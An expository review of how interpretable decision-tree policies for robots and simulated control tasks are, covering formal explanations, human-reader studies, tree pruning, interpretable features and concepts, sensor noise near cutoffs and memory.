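*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) proposes a test for whether a model is inherently explainable, and decision trees pass. Each path gives an if-then statement, and exactly one path applies to any input. These statements are true even when they include redundant tests. "If sectors 1 to 4 are clear and sector 5 is blocked, stop" is true of the toy robot and describes what the software did. A computer can produce a shorter statement in a fraction of a second.

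This is a good defence of trees, but anyone who makes it gives up the claim that a readable model is its own explanation. A second program removes the redundant tests from the path, and a person reading the tree unaided might not find the shortened version. Izza and colleagues draw much the same conclusion, and they think the real advantage of trees is that software can efficiently compute rigorous explanations from them. Rudin's main objection to added explanations is that they may misdescribe the model, but the algorithm guarantees that these ones are correct. For a network, even checking whether a proposed condition is sufficient can take impractically long, whereas for a tree it is always quick.

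Removing redundant tests also can't supply a rule that the tree was unable to express. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) gives the example of the boundary y = x, which a tree can only imitate with many small steps. If an expert network turns towards whichever side has more room, a tree copied from it might turn left because there is more than 1.2 metres on the left and less than 1.1 on the right. Neither test is redundant, but together they don't express the rule that the robot turns towards the roomier side.

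The path has one advantage over the formal definitions, because it records which reading actually produced the stop. When sectors 2 and 5 are both blocked, the tree tests sector 2 first and stops the robot without testing sector 5. Philosophers call this pre-emption. If two people throw stones at a bottle and the first stone breaks it, the first thrower broke the bottle, even though the second stone would have done so a moment later. But the order of the tests in the tree is arbitrary. In an equivalent tree that tested sector 5 first, the path would show sector 5 as the cause, and the robot would behave identically in every situation. The order matters to someone debugging the program, but an onlooker has little reason to care about it.

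The four views of explanation therefore lead to different answers when sectors 2 and 5 are blocked. People who think a readable controller explains itself would accept the path, which states that sector 1 was clear and sector 2 was blocked. McTavish and colleagues would shorten this to "sector 2 is blocked", and would accept "sector 5 is blocked" as an equally good reason. Anyone who asks, as Woodward does, what the action depended on would need to cite both sector 2 and sector 5, because clearing only one of them would not have changed the action.

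A passer-by probably needs to hear "there are two things in my way", because if they heard about only one, they would move only one. An engineer checking for faults needs the path and all five readings. Suppose sector 2 was clear but a reflection had fooled the lidar. From the path alone, the engineer might conclude that a false reading had stopped the robot needlessly. The full readings show that sector 5 was also blocked, so the robot would have been right to stop anyway.

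## Whether people can follow trees as large as robots need

Software can shorten a path to the facts that guaranteed the action, but whether a tree is readable depends on what people can do with it. *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), by the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, describes three levels of test for claims that a model is readable. In the most demanding test, real users do a real task. For example, a hospital's technicians might use a tree to find out why a delivery robot keeps stopping by the lifts. In a less demanding test, lay people do a simplified task, such as working out which action a tree picks for given sensor readings. The least demanding test involves no people, and researchers instead measure a property of the model, such as its number of nodes, as a stand-in for readability.

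Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend using proxy measures in place of tests with people mainly for kinds of model that earlier experiments have shown people can read. Experiments haven't yet shown this for navigation trees as large as MSVIPER's. Roth and colleagues report the node counts and depths of their trees, but experiments with human readers have mostly used far smaller trees.

### One decision and the whole tree

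Lipton's observation that a tree can be easy to work through for one decision but hard to take in as a whole is easy to put into numbers. These come from the sizes that Roth and colleagues give for three of their trees:

| Tree | Tests in the tree | Leaves | Most tests per decision | Most tests per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSVIPER, avoiding obstacles | 205 | 206 | 16 | 160 |
| MSVIPER, finding and following a person | 840 | 841 | 20 | 200 |
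| Trained in one environment, avoiding obstacles | 1,325 | 1,326 | 25 | 250 |

The last column assumes that the robot makes ten decisions a second. A person who checks one test a second could take 160 seconds to work through one second of driving with the smallest tree, and 80 minutes for a 30-second trip. These are upper limits, since many paths are shorter than the longest one, but nobody could keep up with the robot while it moves. People can only read the tree beforehand or check a few decisions in a log afterwards.

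Mistakes also become more likely as paths get longer. Someone who gets each test right 99% of the time would still make a mistake on about one in seven of the longest paths, which have 16 tests. Some of those mistakes would do no harm, because the wrong leaf may name the same action as the right one.

Reading the whole tree is a much bigger job. Suppose an engineer writes it out as rules, one for each leaf, with every test on the path as a condition. Even in the most compact tree with 206 leaves, 50 of the paths have seven tests and 156 have eight, which makes

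50 × 7 + 156 × 8 = 1,598

conditions. Reading them at one a second would take nearly 27 minutes. The real tree needs more, because at least one of its paths has 16 tests.

### What makes a tree hard to read

In *What Makes Classification Trees Comprehensible?* (2016), Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues had 69 people answer 98 questions about decision trees that varied in number of leaves, depth, number of branches at each node and layout. The difficulty of a question depended most on how far down the tree a reader had to go to answer it.

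A large tree is less of a problem for someone who asks about one decision, because the length of the path then matters more than the size of the tree. Finding out whether the robot could ever do a certain thing is harder, since the reader may have to check every leaf, including the deepest.

Trees also may not be the easiest form to read. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) gave people the same kinds of problem in several formats, including decision tables, which are grids that list combinations of conditions with the outcome of each. People were more accurate, faster and more confident with tables than with trees or rules, and they preferred the tables. But tables get unwieldy as conditions multiply, so this advantage may not hold for a robot with 213 features.

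### People working through trees that steer

Much of the evidence on decision trees used for control comes from Matthew Gombolay's research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology. For *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), 15 people filled in an online questionnaire about balancing a pole on a moving cart. Each person received a decision tree, a decision list (a chain of if-then rules) and a simplified neural network, and worked out what each model would do in five situations. They were much faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable and usable.

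The researchers had reduced every weight in the network to one of two values to make the arithmetic manageable. When they showed people the full network afterwards, participants consistently said they would have given up on it. The comparison therefore favored the network, but the tree still did better. The researchers compared only speed and ratings, so the result gives little evidence about how often people reached the right answer.

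*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) measured how accurately people could work out a model's outputs. Its trees have short formulas at their leaves instead of fixed actions. For example, one leaf in a tree for landing a spacecraft sets the main engine to 2.1 times the craft's angle plus 0.2. In the experiment, 34 people calculated what a simulated car would do in traffic, given a tree, the same tree written out as paragraphs, or a neural network. Each person tried three situations per model and calculated two outputs for each, acceleration and lane changing, so the top score per model was six.

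On a simulated stretch of Michigan's I-94 highway, people scored higher with the tree than with the network. They were also faster with the tree and the paragraphs than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable. They did about equally well with the tree and the paragraphs. People didn't improve with practice; they were most accurate and fastest on the first attempt, perhaps because they got tired or because the first situation had fewer cars.

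The paper's trees for this highway had between two and eight leaves, while MSVIPER's tree for avoiding obstacles has 206. The experiment is good evidence that people can work through a small tree more easily than a network, but it does not show how quickly that advantage shrinks as paths get longer.

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023), in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, tested 231 people. Everyone watched a one-minute video of a simulated car on a three-lane highway. The car crashed at the end of one version and reached the finish line in the other, but the same policy drove it in both. People predicted what the car would do, received an explanation of its policy, and predicted again. The explanation was either a decision tree, a text generated from the tree, a tidier version of that text, or a short program.

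People predicted the car's actions best with the tree but rated the text as more usable. An earlier paper, *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), probably reports the same experiment and gives p < 0.001 for both differences, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand tries. Designers who ask users which explanation they like may therefore choose one that helps users less.

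It's a little surprising that the tree beat the text, since both contained the same policy. A likely reason is that readers of a tree can ignore everything on the branch not taken, while readers of the text have to find the relevant sentence. The experiment with 34 people found no such difference, but it may have been too small to detect one.

None of these experiments involved a tree that steers a robot through rooms. The closest was a demonstration in the 2023 paper, where a tree drives one of 14 small robot vehicles around a figure-eight track while a screen highlights the active path. The people who read trees in the experiment worked with simulated traffic.

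### Noticing when the machine is wrong

An operator who can predict a robot's next action may still fail to notice that the action is a bad one. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues had people estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its estimates. People who saw a formula with two features were better at predicting the model's estimates. But seeing the formula made people worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, such as an inflated price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspect the extra detail overloaded people.

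Those models were simple sums, so the result may not hold for trees. It is still a concern, because a path with 16 tests contains far more detail than a formula with two features. Someone who has spent 16 seconds confirming that the tree's output is "drive forward" may not notice the glass door.

Silva, Schrum and colleagues tested this more directly with decision trees in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025). Thirty people directed a simulated self-driving car through a seven-by-seven-block city with roadblocks. At each junction, an assistant suggested a direction and gave a reason as a sentence, a picture with important areas highlighted, or a tree with one path marked. About 30% of the time, the assistant suggested the opposite of the best direction. When it did, its explanation contained a giveaway that participants had learned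 to look for, such as a mention of the weather.

People made fewer mistakes with sentences than with the other kinds of explanation, and they liked sentences best. This seems to conflict with Tambwekar and Gombolay's result, but the tasks were different. People need the whole rule to predict a car's action, whereas in this experiment they only had to spot a suspicious word to catch bad advice, which is easier in a sentence than in a diagram.

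The researchers also wrote the explanation trees by hand, to accompany directions that the assistant found by searching the map for the shortest route. The experiment shows how well people use a tree diagram to catch planted errors. A real fault in a navigation tree has no obvious sign, because the leaf that makes a robot freeze looks just like one that makes it wait sensibly for a pedestrian.

In a follow-up experiment, Silva and colleagues had software choose the kind of explanation each person received. People made fewer mistakes when the software balanced their preferences with what had helped them than when it followed their preferences alone or chose at random. A robot that uses a decision tree could also tailor its explanations, because software can present the same path through the tree as a diagram for an engineer or a sentence for a nurse.

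### Measuring readability without people

Kohler and colleagues wanted to compare many more policies than any group of volunteers could read, so they distilled trained networks from a public collection into about 40,000 simpler policies. These included linear formulas, ordinary decision trees, trees whose tests use weighted sums, and small neural networks. About 35,000 of the policies were for classic control problems such as balancing a pole, about 5,000 were for simulated walking and running machines, and 400 were for Atari games.

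For each policy, they measured the running time per decision and the size of the program. First, however, they rewrote every policy as plain code with each operation spelled out. For a car that has to rock its way out of a valley, the rewritten linear policy calculates three sums, one of which is

0.969 × position − 30.830 × speed + 0.575

and picks the action with the largest. The rewriting matters because a software library can run a large model about as fast as a small one. Without it, policies of the same kind got nearly identical scores even when some were much bigger than others.

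Kohler and colleagues found that trees needed less time per decision than networks, but some networks had smaller programs than trees with a similar number of parameters. A tree runs only one of its paths at a time, but its program has to contain all of them. The kind of policy that best balanced reward and readability was a small network for landing a spacecraft and a tree for Pong.

Kohler and colleagues point out that their results agree with earlier user studies, which found trees easier to understand than models based on equations. That agreement gives the stand-ins some support, but the researchers didn't test any people themselves. Running time also probably understates how much easier a tree is for a person to work through. A processor multiplies two decimals almost as quickly as it compares them, but most people need pencil and paper to multiply them.

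They then looked for properties of a task that predict how readable its policies will be. The number of inputs was the best predictor of running time, with an importance of 80.87 out of 100, followed by the length of the expert's runs at 11.39. The number of inputs also best predicted program size, though less clearly, at 35.52. Fairly readable policies could play Pong, which has 20 inputs in their version, and control the half-cheetah, which has 17. No distilled policy of any kind could solve Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 inputs.

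XAI-N and MSVIPER have 213 inputs indoors, so on this evidence we shouldn't expect their trees to be small. The comparison is loose, because floor patches are yes-or-no values and many of them rarely matter. MSVIPER's outdoor tree had more than 900 inputs but needed only eight tests. Tree size seems to depend on how many inputs a good driver has to use, and in a room full of furniture that is probably a lot.

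In the same experiments, policies trained only on the expert's runs did worse on the control problems and the walking machines than policies that had steered during data collection. This fits the suspicion that XAI-N's extracted tree crashed because it was trained only on the expert's runs.

Kohler and colleagues also raise a problem specific to policies, which is that someone following a robot has to read the model again at every step, whereas someone checking a loan decision reads it once. They also added up the running time over whole runs, and the trade-offs stayed the same. They warn that such totals need care, because on some tasks a better policy finishes sooner and so needs fewer readings.

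### Getting a tree down to a readable size

If a tree is too big to read, engineers can cut parts of it off. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* compares three ways of doing this. The simplest limits the depth. Another stops splitting where nearly all the recorded situations call for the same action. The third, which did best on most tasks, works by trial and error:

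1. The software runs the tree and counts how often the policy reaches each node.
2. It removes a batch of the least-visited nodes.
3. It runs the smaller tree and compares the reward. If the reward has dropped by more than a set amount, it restores the batch, splits it in half and tries each half separately.
4. It merges neighbouring leaves that name the same action, which doesn't change the tree's behaviour, and starts again.

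This is what happened to a tree for landing a spacecraft, a task that counts as solved at an average reward of 200:

| Leaves | Average reward | Share of the network's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 62.1% |
| 121 | 136.8 | 51.9% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78.4% |
| 31 | 168.2 | 63.9% |

The software removed 97% of the leaves, and the tree with 32 leaves still solved the task, but its reward fell by about 11 percentage points, measured as a share of the network's reward. The tree with 126 leaves did worse than the one with 32. Chance may explain part of this, because rewards varied a great deal between landings and picking the best of many pruned trees favors lucky ones. Pruning can also improve a tree by removing branches that fitted the recorded data too closely. On most tasks, the reward fell sharply once the tree shrank below a certain size.

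The second step is the dangerous one for a robot, because the policy seldom reaches the leaf for a table leg 15 centimetres away, which makes that leaf one of the first candidates for removal. The paper acknowledges that some rarely visited nodes are crucial, which is why the software checks the reward after each cut. But this check protects the robot only if the test runs include enough close calls for removing such a leaf to lower the reward noticeably.

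A tree can also manage with fewer leaves if each leaf holds a formula instead of a fixed output. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, a 32-leaf tree with fixed outputs scored 192.4 at landing a spacecraft. An eight-leaf tree scored 190.1 when each leaf's formula used one feature, and 258.4 when it used two. The reader has a smaller tree to follow but has to do some multiplication at the end.

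On the I-94 highway, a tree with four leaves and two features per formula earned slightly more reward than a network with 71,426 adjustable numbers, and the tree made no unsafe lane changes in ten test drives. Another tree with four leaves, but only one feature per formula, made 30. Both trees are small enough for most people to follow, so being readable doesn't make a tree safe, though it may help someone find out why the second tree drives so badly.

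These highway trees show that a very small tree can drive well in at least one demanding simulation. But their 19 inputs were easier to use than raw lidar readings, because they included the distance and speed of each nearby car, which another system had already worked out from sensor data. If the number of inputs matters as much as Kohler and colleagues' results suggest, engineers who want a readable navigation tree may gain more from better features than from pruning.

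Xiong and colleagues search for the best tree of a given size, so they don't have to prune an oversized one. They assume that a person can follow a tree with a limited depth or number of leaves. The pruning paper uses the number of leaves only as a proxy for readability, cautioning that a larger tree with clear features could be easier to read than a smaller one, and it calls for studies with real users.

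### Whether predicting the next action is understanding

Most of these experiments test whether people who are shown a tree can work out its next action. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, gave this test to 30 people trained in reinforcement learning. The tree came from a network that plays the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*, and participants had to infer its action in four situations. In the paper's worked example, the reader checks whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, feature 4 is at most 2,304.729 and feature 2 is at most 6,694.608. All three are true, so the tree's output is action 7.

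Anyone who can compare two numbers can do this without knowing that the game has ghosts. A neural network computed the features from the screen, and Qian and Zhao acknowledge that these features have no explicit meaning. Even a perfect score would show only that people can work through the tree by following three instructions in order. It would be poor evidence that they understand how the tree plays.

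Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, repeated the test with 50 people and a new way of making the tree. They plot the answers, response times and trust ratings, but don't state what share of the answers was correct. The four questions give values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12. Those values fit the tree in the earlier paper but not the new one, whose worked example tests features 13, 7 and 11 against cutoffs of about 20 or less. The participants probably read the older tree, in which case the experiment provides no evidence about the new method.

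*ReShap* cuts the trees in its diagrams to a depth of three, or at most eight leaves, to keep them legible, but the rewards it reports are for the full trees. Engineers could easily make the same mistake by showing visitors a diagram of the top few tests when the robot uses hundreds.

The experiment with 34 people also suggests that people think little about the situation when they work out an action. Some of them saw a picture of the traffic alongside the numbers, and they generally scored slightly lower than those who didn't. The picture should have helped if people had been reasoning about the driving.

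Tracing a path also doesn't test understanding in Räz's sense, which includes predicting a model's general behaviour without calculating. Tambwekar and Gombolay's experiment comes closer, at least for one participant. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* reports that this participant said the tree had drawn attention to the other car that mattered most to the AI's decisions. The nearest car was indeed the most important factor. Someone who knows this general fact about the policy can make reasonable guesses about traffic they have never seen.

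Researchers can also test whether an explanation corrects a mistaken belief. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024), people watched videos of a car doing something unusual. One group received an explanation drawn from the car's own network, and the other was told only that the car had learned from human drivers. Everyone then read a driver's wrong idea of why the car had acted that way and rated how much they agreed with it. The car didn't run on a decision tree, but the method would suit one. If no test in a navigation tree could tell a person from a box, someone who has read the tree should be able to reject the idea that the robot stopped because it recognised a person.

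A better test of MSVIPER's tree than tracing paths would be to let engineers study it for an hour and then take it away. Given a floor plan with a few boxes on it, they would draw the robot's route, mark any place where it might get stuck, and say which box to move to free it. A second group would spend the hour watching videos of the robot instead, then do the same tasks. If the second group did just as well, the tree would have added little to what people can learn by watching the robot.

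## Whether tests on sensor readings mean anything to an operator

Someone can follow every test on a path correctly and still not know what the path means in the room. The path below is an invention, not part of XAI-N's real tree, but it tests only features that XAI-N has:

```
column 4, row 3 occupied two steps ago?   yes
column 4, row 3 occupied now?             no
column 5, row 3 occupied now?             yes
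previous action above 3.5?                yes
--> stay still
```

To put this into words, a reader needs the dimensions of the floor grid. Row 3 covers distances of 50 to 70 centimetres from the robot's centre and each column is 24 degrees wide, so a patch in that row is about 20 by 25 centimetres. The reader also needs to know how long a step lasts and which side the column numbers start from, but Roth and colleagues state neither. If the numbers start on the right, column 4 covers 24 to 48 degrees to the right of straight ahead, and column 5 covers 0 to 24 degrees.

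The last test, "above 3.5", is odder because it applies to the previous action, which XAI-N represents as a single feature. Roth and colleagues number the actions from 1 to 6. If the software uses those numbers, the test is true when the robot has just stayed still (4), driven forward and right (5) or rotated right (6). Standing still has little in common with turning right apart from being next to it in the list.

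In plain words, something was about 60 centimetres away on the right a moment ago. That spot is now empty, and something is in the next spot, closer to straight ahead. The robot has just stood still or turned right, and now it waits.

This could describe a person walking in front of the robot. But the grid turns with the robot, so if the robot has been rotating right, a chair leg would also shift from column 4 to column 5. Waiting makes sense only for the person, but the decision path is the same in both cases. Software could easily convert the columns to degrees and the rows to centimetres, but it couldn't add "person" or "chair leg" because XAI-N has no feature for either, so the operator has to look at the room.

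### Interpretable models and interpretable variables

*Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (Bearth, Lechner and colleagues, 2025), which uses decision trees to assign unemployed people in Switzerland to training programmes, distinguishes two kinds of interpretability. *Model interpretability* concerns whether people can follow the model's structure, and *variable interpretability* concerns whether they understand the variables it tests. The invented path has high model interpretability but low variable interpretability.

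Their own method can make a variable hard to interpret and then restore its meaning. To keep a sensitive attribute such as citizenship from influencing the assignments, they replace each person's value on a feature with that person's rank within their own group. A test might then be "earnings rank above 0.6", which would mean little to a caseworker, so they convert the cutoff back for each group. For example, using invented figures, 0.6 might become 5,000 francs a month for citizens and 4,200 for foreigners. Each group then has its own tree, with tests in francs.

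Restating the tests in the original variables doesn't help with XAI-N's patches. About 51 of the lidar's 512 beams fall in each column, and "column 4, row 3 occupied" presumably means that at least one of them measured between 50 and 70 centimetres. This is accurate but no clearer, because distances along numbered beams mean less to an operator than francs do to a caseworker.

Xiong and colleagues call a small tree decomposable because each node is an understandable rule. But a rule is understandable only if its variables are interpretable, and limiting the tree's size doesn't make them interpretable.

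### Four kinds of input

Engineers can choose what a tree tests. This table compares four kinds of input, with invented tests for a driving robot:

| Input | Example of a test | What it tells a reader | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw lidar distance | Beam 212 below 0.83 m | Something is within 83 cm in one exact direction | What it is and how wide it is |
| Grid patch | Column 4, row 3 occupied | Something is in one small area of floor | What it is |
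| Quantity designed by engineers | Time to collision below 2 s | The robot will soon hit something if it carries on | Whether it is close or approaching fast |
| Learned concept | "Person ahead" above 0.58 | The software considers a person likely | Why the software considers a person likely |

Raw distances are the easiest readings to check, because an operator can do it with a tape measure. But showing people the lidar beams doesn't necessarily help them understand the robot's decisions. In de Heuvel and colleagues' virtual-reality experiment, making the beams visible had no significant effect on how well people ranked objects by their importance to the robot's decisions, although it did make the display seem significantly more plausible to them.

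Grid patches reduce hundreds of distance readings to a rough floor plan, but the patches vary in size. In XAI-N, a patch is about 8 centimetres wide in the nearest row, but nearly one and a half metres wide and a metre deep in the farthest, where "occupied" could mean a broom handle or a group of people.

A quantity designed by engineers can combine several readings into something people already care about. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, do this for the simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart. They add a feature called pole urgency:

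urgency = angle + K × angular velocity

If the constant K is in seconds, urgency is the angle the pole would reach after K seconds at its present rate. With K = 0.5, a pole that leans 0.10 radians to the right but is swinging back at 0.30 radians per second has an urgency of 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05. A pole that leans only 0.02 radians to the right but is falling further right at the same speed has an urgency of 0.02 + 0.15 = 0.17. The second pole is more upright but needs correcting sooner.

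Pole urgency lets a tree capture the trade-off between angle and speed in one test, instead of approximating it in steps with separate tests of each. Al-Tamari and Kadour's tree, which is at most seven tests deep, kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 runs. They don't report results for a tree without the feature, so it isn't clear how much the feature contributed.

Anyone who has balanced a broom on their hand can understand pole urgency once they know the definition. The obvious equivalent for a driving robot is time to collision, the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. But somebody has to think of such quantities, and a formula for "that person is about to step back" is hard to imagine.

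### ConceptTree

Learned concepts come closest to the way people talk about a scene. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptTree*, use them with a real robot arm that does kitchen tasks in front of a fixed camera. Their tree doesn't control the motors. It picks the next skill, such as "open the microwave", and a separately trained controller carries it out. They build the system like this:

1. A language model receives the task, the list of skills and the correct sequence of skills. It proposes yes-or-no concepts that a single picture can settle, such as "microwave door open" or "bread inside microwave".
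2. People go through the list and delete concepts that are ambiguous, invisible to the camera, irrelevant or duplicated.
3. GPT-5.1, a model that can interpret images, marks each concept as true or false in a sample of pictures. Its instructions are to answer "false" when in doubt. To save money, it labels only the first of every 50 pictures, and the other 49 get the same labels.
4. An image-recognition network, which stays fixed, turns each picture into 512 numbers. Training adds one layer that converts these into a value between 0 and 1 for each concept. The layer learns to match GPT-5.1's labels and also to produce values that help predict the right skill.
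5. A standard program fits a decision tree, at most seven tests deep, to the concept values and the correct skills.

When the robot is working, GPT-5.1 is no longer involved. The camera takes a picture, the network and the added layer calculate the concept values, and the tree picks a skill. In one version, the tree also receives the concept values from the previous decision.

Wen and colleagues measured how much of each task the system got through before its first wrong choice of skill:

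| Task | Concepts | Tree, current picture only | Tree, with previous concepts | Vision-language model, with history | Average tests per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting away fruit and snacks | 17 | 95.6% | 94.9% | 43.1% | 3.2 |
| Heating bread | 11 | 35.7% | 84.6% | 68.0% | 3.8 |
| Preparing cola and storing milk | 14 | 78.4% | 95.1% | 19.6% | 4.1 |
| Making coffee | 21 | 22.6% | 37.1% | 5.5% | 5.8 |

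The vision-language model in the fifth column chooses the skill directly from pictures and text. The tree did much better on every task, though it was still poor at making coffee. Wen and colleagues also tried a linear formula with the same concepts, which was perfect on the fruit task but worse than the tree on the other three.

On the first three tasks, a typical decision depends on three or four statements about doors, food and containers, which almost anyone can read. But the setting helps a great deal, in ways that a delivery robot's would not: the camera never moves, the arm returns to a standard position after each skill so that it doesn't block the view, and each task has its own list of concepts for objects the engineers knew about beforehand.

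### Whether the opacity has only moved

The obvious objection is that the tree leaves the difficult part of the decision, such as whether the bread is in the microwave, to a neural network that nobody can read. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, the bread was plainly inside, but the tree chose "open the microwave" instead of "close the microwave". It did so because the value for "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, below the tree's cutoff of 0.578. The path shows exactly which test went wrong, but not why the value was 0.555.

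The tests' names can also be misleading. In one case the software rated the bread as slightly more likely to be inside the microwave than not, but the test result was "bread inside microwave: no", which a reader would probably take to mean that the software had classed the microwave as empty. In another example, the cutoff for "cabinet door open" was 0.29. CART-style fitting places each cutoff wherever it best separates the skills, so "yes" can mean different degrees of confidence at different nodes.

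The fourth step of the method is a further reason for caution, because values that help predict the skill may stop matching their names. Wen and colleagues varied the weight on predicting the skill from 0 to 1. The best trees improved from 44% to 80% for coffee but got worse for cola, from 90% to 75%. They suggest that a heavy weight can distort the concepts in easier tasks. A value labelled "pot empty" might then partly track how far along the recipe is.

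Defenders of concepts can reply that people can check them one at a time. An operator can look in the microwave and see the bread, but can't look at a kitchen and tell what the 37th number in a network's middle layer should be. When Wen and colleagues changed only the bread value, setting it to 1.0, the tree selected the right skill. To find the value to change, their method compares the faulty path with the nearest path that ends in the right skill, and picks the concept at the node where the two paths diverge. Someone therefore has to know what the right skill was. Wen and colleagues give one such example per task, which shows that a correction can work but not how often it does.

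Models that classify pictures provide some broader evidence. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test on two standard sets of pictures, in which the researchers raised the value of every concept labelled as present in a picture and had the model classify the picture again. As a control, they shuffled which name went with which value. They conclude that the benefit of corrections depends on the names matching what the model has learned. That match depends on good labels. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring What Matters* that concepts and labels from language models can contain errors that are hard to measure, and ConceptTree gets its labels from GPT-5.1.

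Short paths also reduce the errors caused by faulty detectors. In a task from Skirzyński and colleagues, a Sudoku board is valid only if all 27 of its rows, columns and blocks are. If each has its own detector, and each detector is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of rejecting a valid board is 1 − 0.99²⁷, or about 24%. A path with four such tests has only about a 4% chance of including a wrong result, and some wrong results won't change the action.

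Averages like these can hide the worst cases. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a policy can do very badly even when every concept detector is nearly perfect, if the few errors occur where telling two things apart matters most. For example, a "person ahead" detector could be right 99.9% of the time and still miss most people in wheelchairs. Raman and colleagues also sensibly propose keeping the concepts an agent needs to distinguish situations that call for different actions. In their experiments, choosing concepts this way made corrections more effective.

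A supervisor has time to step in when a robot arm pauses between skills, but nobody can correct a driving robot's concepts ten times a second, so correction would mostly happen afterwards. An engineer could go through a log, find that "person ahead" was wrong before a collision, and retrain that one detector. I think that is an advantage over a single network, which may have no separate part to retrain.

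### Readings close to a cutoff

Every lidar reading contains a small random error. In *RangeNav*, Foo, Patel and colleagues (2026) train a navigation robot in simulation and add errors of roughly a centimetre to the distances of nearby objects. An error that small can change a decision tree's output.

Suppose a tree turns the robot left if the distance ahead is below 1 metre and otherwise drives it forward. A box stands 1.005 metres away, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. A reading falls below the cutoff whenever the error is more than half a centimetre in that direction, which happens about 31% of the time. At ten decisions a second, the robot gets about three commands to turn and seven to drive forward. The chance that two successive commands differ is

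2 × 0.31 × 0.69 ≈ 0.43

If the robot stayed at that distance, its command would change about four times a second, although nothing in the room had moved.

The problem occurs only in a narrow band of distances. With the box at 1.05 metres, noise would cause a false turn less than once in a million readings. A robot approaching the box at 1 metre per second travels 10 centimetres between decisions, so it soon passes the band. Noise matters more when the robot stands still, moves forward slowly or drives alongside a wall.

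Grid patches have the same weakness at their edges. A chair leg 70 centimetres away is on the border between rows 3 and 4, so it may appear in row 3 in one sweep and row 4 in the next. A tree that compares successive sweeps would treat this change as movement.

A policy can also switch back and forth without noise. Al-Tamari and Kadour's tree rapidly reversed the force on the cart, while the network it came from made smooth adjustments. Al-Tamari and Kadour warn that these reversals could wear out real hardware. They happen because the tree jumps from one fixed output to another, so a network that chooses among a few fixed actions, like XAI-N's expert, can flip in the same way.

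A common remedy is to use two cutoffs. The robot starts turning when the distance falls below 0.95 metres and stops turning only when it rises above 1.05. A tree can do this if the previous action is one of its features, though this adds a test to the path. XAI-N has that feature, but its tree receives each patch already marked as occupied or free, so it has no distance to compare with a second cutoff.

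An operator may learn more from the margin, meaning the difference between the reading and the cutoff, than from the test result. "The box was closer than 1 metre" is true of a reading of 99.8 centimetres, but it doesn't show that the next reading might have produced a different action. Software could print the margin beside each test. In the microwave example, this would have shown that the bread value missed the cutoff by only 0.023.

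### Memory and richer sensing

Some decisions depend on things the robot can no longer sense. Suppose a robot leaves a junction by the left-hand corridor, reaches a dead end, comes back and faces the same way as before. Its lidar readings are now much the same as the first time. A policy that uses only the current readings will choose the left-hand corridor again.

*Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) states that when an agent observes only part of its surroundings, the latest observation generally isn't enough to choose the best action, so the agent needs some summary of what came before. Roth and colleagues also describe XAI-N's task as partly observable. Their summary consists of three sweeps and one previous action, which would cover a fifth of a second at ten sweeps a second. Covering 20 seconds in the same way would take 200 grids, or 14,000 patch features.

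Foo and colleagues' robot, a four-legged Unitree B2-W, has a much richer input and a longer memory. Its lidar produces an image of 32 by 180 distances, and a network compresses these 5,760 numbers into 3,072. A second network combines them with the goal and the robot's own motion, and updates a memory of 512 numbers at every step:

new memory = f(compressed scan, motion, goal, old memory)

The action depends on the new memory. Foo and colleagues ran the robot without a map through crowds, unlit spaces and construction sites. They credit the memory with helping it avoid dead ends it had already tried, but they don't report a version without the memory, so its contribution is hard to measure.

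Richer perception helped the robot reach its goal more often. When the compressing network was trained only to reproduce the distances, the robot succeeded in 63.4% of runs in the main simulated environments. When the network was also trained to label what each beam had hit and to draw a floor plan, the figure rose to 95.5%. However, the eight labels include vehicles, rocks and water but not people.

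An engineer could give the 512 memory numbers to a decision tree, but a test such as "memory number 212 above 0.31" would mean even less to an operator than a test on column 4, row 3.

Some recent work lets decision trees use images and a little memory in a more readable form. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) presents iTRACE, a system built for a skiing video game, a grid world and a simulated highway. One language model names the useful features, such as the position of the next gate. Another writes code to extract them from pictures, and a small neural network learns to imitate that code, which is far too slow to use in training. The software calculates the skier's sideways speed from the change in position between two frames.

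The resulting trees scored nearly as well as a network that worked directly from the images. The small network usually matched the code's yes-or-no features more than 95% of the time, but this measures agreement with the code, which can be wrong. The researchers didn't test whether people could understand the trees.

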